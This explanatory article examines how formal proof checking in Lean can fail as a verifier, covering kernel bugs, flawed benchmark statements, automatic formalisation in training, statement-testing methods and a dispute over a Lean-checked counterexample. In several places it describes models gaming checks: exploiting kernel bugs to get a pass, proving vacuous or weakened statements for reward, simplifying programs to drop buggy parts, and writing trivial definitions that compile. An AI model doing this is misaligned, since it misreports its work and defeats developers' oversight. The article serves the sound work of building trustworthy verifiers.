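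An honest author is unlikely to trigger any of these faults by accident. But people used AI to help find or exploit all three, and a model searching for a PASS could look for similar ones. Hickey's description of the kernel as an "incorruptible referee" is too strong, because both July fixes came during the five weeks of that project. The fixes are no reason to think that any of the project's proofs are wrong.

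### Using a second kernel

Users can reduce their dependence on one kernel by also checking proofs with another. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests checkers for Lean proofs, lists more than 30 checkers and variants, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. A second check takes little time. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel checks all of Mathlib, which has over 250,000 theorems, in 33.7 minutes, and Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, takes 16 minutes. This speed also makes it practical to recheck old proofs after developers fix a kernel bug, though a model already trained on proofs the kernel wrongly accepted would still have learned from them.

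Proof checkers can share mistakes too. Lean4Lean is written in Lean, but its design comes directly from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two therefore probably share some bugs.

Even separately written checkers give limited protection against an attacker. Nanoda did not have the bug behind the false Collatz proof, but it accepted the proof because the proof also exploited a different bug in nanoda, which its developers had only recently fixed. Two unrelated bugs would rarely affect the same honest proof, but an attacker can write a proof that exploits both. A second checker still forces the attacker to find two bugs instead of one, provided that users keep both programs up to date.

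A proof that the kernel itself is correct would be a stronger safeguard. Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, extended with axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent. But a program can still implement the rules of that logic wrongly, so in *Lean4Lean* Carneiro later began to prove that the checker's code follows them, and completed the proof for parts of the code.

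## What can still be wrong when the proof is accepted?

A proof kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but a person or a model has to write that statement. If the statement leaves out a requirement, the kernel can correctly accept a proof that a useless program satisfies it. This Lean code repeats the omission from the sorting example.

```lean
-- Requirement: the output is in ascending order
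def SortSpec (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, (f l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

-- A "sorting" function that always returns the empty list
def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_correct : SortSpec emptySort :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

`SortSpec` requires that no number in the output is larger than a later one, but it doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. The last line proves that `emptySort` meets this specification, because an empty list is always in order. The proof is valid and uses no extra axioms. Comparator would accept it too, because the trusted copy of the statement lacks the same requirement. If the author added that requirement as `∧ (f l).Perm l`, the theorem would be false, because `emptySort` fails it on any non-empty list.

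The kernel worked correctly, but the statement is a weak oracle. The result is a false acceptance, because `emptySort` does not sort.

### Faults in formal statements

A missing requirement is one of several ways in which a formal statement can differ from the task.

| Fault | Sorting example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | The theorem covers only lists that are empty and contain a 3 | Every function satisfies it |
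| Missing requirement | The output need not be a rearrangement of the input | `emptySort` satisfies it |
| Wrong definition | "Rearrangement" means having the same set of values | A function that returns [1,1,2,3] for [3,1,2] can satisfy it |
| Too strong | Each number must be strictly larger than the one before | No function can satisfy it, because [2,2] has no such ordering |

A theorem is called vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of such a theorem is no evidence about the task. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems in Lean, about an endless word that repeats with a minimal period of N letters. To express "minimal", an early Lean version assumed that no number below N was a period. That included zero, which always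 counts as a period because shifting a word by zero places doesn't change it. A model could therefore derive a contradiction and "prove" the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

Leaving a requirement out of a theorem's conclusion makes the theorem easier to prove, while leaving out an assumption makes it cover more cases, some of which may make it false. Another CombiBench problem asks for a proof that the midpoints between 997 points include at least 1,991 different points. The first Lean version was false because it did not assume that the points were different. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint. Missing conditions are common in machine-written statements. Experts who examined 31 problematic Lean lemmas written by models for *MathlibLemma* (2026) found that 25 lacked a condition and five appeared to be false as stated.

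Lean's definitions can also change a statement's meaning. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath compares the numbers of the form a² + 1 with those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, the second set contains the first. For example, both a = 1 and b = 1 give 2. In the Lean version, 1 − 4 = 0, so b = 1 gives 5. No other value of b gives 2, so the statement that the second set contains the first is false.

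### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such faults and ran them on five Lean benchmarks. They covered 13 collections with 10,318 problems, counting different versions and subsets separately. The programs reported 4,833 findings, and the researchers count 398 of these as mechanically proven.

Most findings are warnings about risky operations. When a statement divides by b, for example, a program tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that b is not zero. If it can't, it issues a warning, but b may still be non-zero for a reason the program missed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems and 13 to be false alarms.

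The proven findings have stronger evidence. For some, a program tried small values until it found a counterexample. For others, it derived a contradiction from the theorem's assumptions. But 199 of the 398 proven findings are axioms added in ProverBench's files, and an added axiom may be true. The audit gives the example that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, which is true because the left side exceeds the right by 1/(1 + a), which is positive. Such an axiom lets a solver assume something it should have proved, but it does not show that any statement is false or vacuous.

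| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (one of seven versions) | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The totals are not an error rate, because one statement can produce several findings and the audit counts some problems many times. It includes seven versions of miniF2F, two of which contain the same statements in a different arrangement.

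A low count of proven faults does not show that a benchmark is accurate. The programs of Ammanamanchi and colleagues proved only five faults in ProofNet, because they check for mathematical defects and cannot compare a statement with the English problem. In another audit, An and colleagues judged whether ProofNet's statements matched their sources. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses their labels, which mark 204 of the 367 statements in its comparison as incorrect.

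Language models can make that comparison, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of error in 92 problems whose faults were already known. The model found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a model's benchmark score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak can raise scores instead. When the researchers replaced ProofNet's weakened statements with corrected ones, the models' scores fell.

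### Translating answers automatically

People can't write a formal statement for every training problem, so developers have models translate the problems into formal language, a process called automatic formalisation. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used this to train models on mathematics problems without an answer key.

1. The model in training answers a problem eight times, and the most common answer goes forward.
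2. A second model translates the problem and that answer into as many as eight Lean statements.
3. A third model compares the translations with the original and selects one.
4. A fourth model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the statement, and Lean checks each proof.

If the proof for an answer succeeds, the attempts that gave that answer earn a reward. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the Lean pipeline accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right answers. For a language model that judged the answers directly, those figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. They imply that, for every 1,000 right answers judged, the Lean pipeline accepted about half as many wrong answers as the language model (about 160 versus 305) but rejected about three times as many right ones (120 versus 39).

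About one in six of the answers that passed was wrong, although Lean had accepted a proof for each. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to the steps before the proof. A faithful translation of a wrong answer is a false statement, which has no proof, so a wrong answer almost certainly passes only if it was mistranslated. In a separate test on 500 problems, 12.3% of the translations that the model approved in step 3 were unfaithful.

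Chen and colleagues describe failed translations as conservative errors, because an answer without a proof doesn't pass. This is true when the translation fails to compile, but if it compiles and has the wrong meaning, a wrong answer can pass with a valid proof.

The pipeline was still useful for training. Across nine benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 43.9%, the same as one trained with the answer key. One trained with the language-model judge averaged 41.6%. Part of the gain came from a substitute reward for problems where no proof succeeded.

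Requiring only that a translation compiles is a much weaker check. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a project that began with this rule and got empty files for its first five translations. The developers then required at least one substantive definition, and the model defined "congruent number" as `True`. After they strengthened the instructions against trivial definitions, the model wrote a correct definition but omitted the theorem.

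Translation can also cause false rejections. *LeanSide* (2026) is a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean and checks them. In a study of the system, experts judged 56 proofs fully correct, but it marked 11 of them as containing an error and four as incomplete.

### Testing the statement

Testers can run falsification tests on a formal statement before anyone relies on a proof of it. Some of these tests give conclusive results, but none shows that the statement has the intended meaning.

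| Test | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the negation | The statement is false | Whether the translation or the original claim is at fault |
| Find a case that meets the assumptions | The theorem is not vacuous | Whether the assumptions are the right ones |
| Evaluate known-good and known-bad examples | The statement gives a verdict that contradicts a label | Whether the label is right, and what happens on other examples |
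| Prove the same theorem about a faulty program | The statement allows that fault | Which other faults it allows |

The sorting specification that requires strictly increasing numbers fails the first test, because a tester can prove that [2,2] has no valid output. `SortSpec` fails the third, because it allows both the empty list and [1,2,2] as outputs for [3,1,2]. It also fails the fourth, because Lean accepts a proof that `emptySort` meets it. The fourth test resembles running a harness on mutants of a quicksort program, except that a proof covers every input.

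The fourth test is less informative when the prover finds no proof. The specification may exclude the faulty program, or a proof may exist that the prover isn't good enough to find. To confirm the first explanation, the tester has to prove that the faulty program violates the specification.

A tester can also change the theorem's statement and try the old proof again. Mei and Douglas do this in a project that translates NIST's Digital Library of Mathematical Functions into Lean. They replace the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder. If the proof still compiles, it never used the original conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. They added this test after a language-model review approved a translation whose assumptions about the zeros of certain functions could not all be true.

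The placeholder test can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use. It can also flag a sound theorem whose assumptions are meant to conflict. For example, a theorem that no object has two particular properties may take the form "if an object had both, a contradiction would follow".

Mei and Douglas also calculate both sides of an equation at sample points to quickly catch a wrong sign or a missing factor. This check can miss an error that appears only at isolated points, and it can't detect that a statement covers fewer cases than the source.

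Mei and Douglas combine these tests with two reviews by language models. In one, a model compares the Lean statement with the source. In the other, one model translates the Lean back into English without seeing any comments, and another compares the translation with the source. A statement has to pass every check that applies to it. They compared this combination with a single review by GPT-5.5.

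| Test set | Wrong statements accepted: GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong statements accepted: all checks | Right statements rejected: GPT-5.5 alone | Right statements rejected: all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 28 of 289 | 5 of 289 | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 10 of 106 | 3 of 106 | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 26 of 204 | 14 of 204 | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The full set of checks accepted far fewer wrong statements but rejected many more right ones, as expected when any one check can reject a statement. Some of the improvement may come from the additional language-model review rather than the mechanical tests. The improvement was largest on the special-functions test set. That set comes from Mei and Douglas's own project and includes deliberate errors modelled on the project's past mistakes, so the checks may suit it unusually well.

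Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that better tools cannot remove human judgement altogether. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program needs a formal version of the question. Someone then has to decide whether that version is faithful, which was the original problem. They base this argument on a 1988 article by the philosopher James Fetzer about the limits of program verification.

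A person still has to make some judgement, but tests can make it easier. It takes little skill to see that [1,2,2] is not a sorted version of [3,1,2], but it is harder to notice that a definition of sorting lacks a condition. A tester who labels that one example correctly will find the gap without having to spot it in advance.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, each with a Lean proof. One was a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes about certain infinite groups. Each group has an algebra built from it, called the group von Neumann algebra, and Connes conjectured that two such groups with the same algebra must be the same group. A counterexample is a pair of different groups that meet the conjecture's conditions and share an algebra.

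One condition is that every element x of the group except the identity has infinitely many conjugates gxg⁻¹. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that OpenAI's groups did not meet this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rejected the critique, and commentators pointed to an apparent error in its group theory. The critique seemed to be machine-generated, and the institution named on it appeared to exist only as a website.

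Kallel and El Louadi write that, as of 28 August, the dispute was unresolved and no qualified specialist had publicly said they had read the formal statement and confirmed its meaning. By then, at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples from different laboratories were circulating. Kallel and El Louadi take no position on whether OpenAI's counterexample is correct.

The Lean proof has no gaps and uses only the three standard axioms. Kallel and El Louadi also found that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the usual way. But they believe reading the statement can't settle the dispute, because the critics question whether the supporting lemmas apply to the groups OpenAI constructed.

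That view seems too pessimistic. If the theorem requires the condition and defines it correctly, a valid proof must establish it for the groups in the theorem. If a lemma did not apply to those groups, the kernel should have rejected the step that used it. The kernel could have a bug, or the critics could be right about the accompanying written explanation, but an error in the explanation would not affect the formal theorem.

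People still have to judge the other definitions. The statement is 223 lines long and introduces 22 definitions of its own, including one for the von Neumann algebra and one for property (T), another of the conjecture's conditions. Property (T) restricts how a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. An expert has to decide whether this leaves out any case that matters.

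The review status in the release's own records is "agent-reviewed", although a person may have read the statements without recording it. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with an OpenAI result from May, a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a version they had checked themselves, and other mathematicians soon accepted it. Two cases can't show that the missing human review caused the dispute, since the Connes result may also be harder to assess.

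### Does formal checking remove human review?

Critics who work with proof assistants warn that formal work can be done as carelessly as any other. An author may define a concept in a way that makes the theorem trivial. A model asked to verify a complicated program may simplify it, removing the parts that contain the bugs, and then prove only the simplified version correct.

Kallel and El Louadi add that automatic checking removes a safeguard. Someone who checks a proof by hand has to understand the objects in it, and so may notice that the statement is wrong. When a kernel checks the proof, nobody has to read it, so a person has to review the statement separately.

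Human reviewers make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a ProofNet linear algebra exercise for omitting the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. The textbook does make this assumption, so the translation is not exact, but the theorem is true without it, given Lean's standard axioms.

The main reply to critics of formal checking is that it leaves much less to read. In OpenAI's August release, the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements take up 55.6 kilobytes, so a reader who trusts the kernel can skip more than 99% of the text. Unlike an ordinary verifier, a statement also has no parser, timeout or exit code to get wrong. Even a verified checker could print "verified" for every input it rejects if two calls were swapped.

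Length is a poor measure of the work, however, because the release's twelve statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each with its standard meaning. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using definitions from Lean's mathematical library wherever they exist, because many people have already examined those. This would leave fewer definitions for a specialist to check.

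The saving is smaller when every task needs a new statement. A developer with 10,000 training tasks would have 10,000 statements to review, and if 5% were wrong, a model could earn rewards on 500 tasks by proving the wrong thing. Provers do find such gaps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a Lean version of an Erdős problem that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly short proof is therefore a good reason for developers to reread the statement.

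Formal checking saves the most review work when many tasks share one specification. Once someone has checked that a sorting specification requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same elements as the input, developers can use it to judge every sorting program a model writes.
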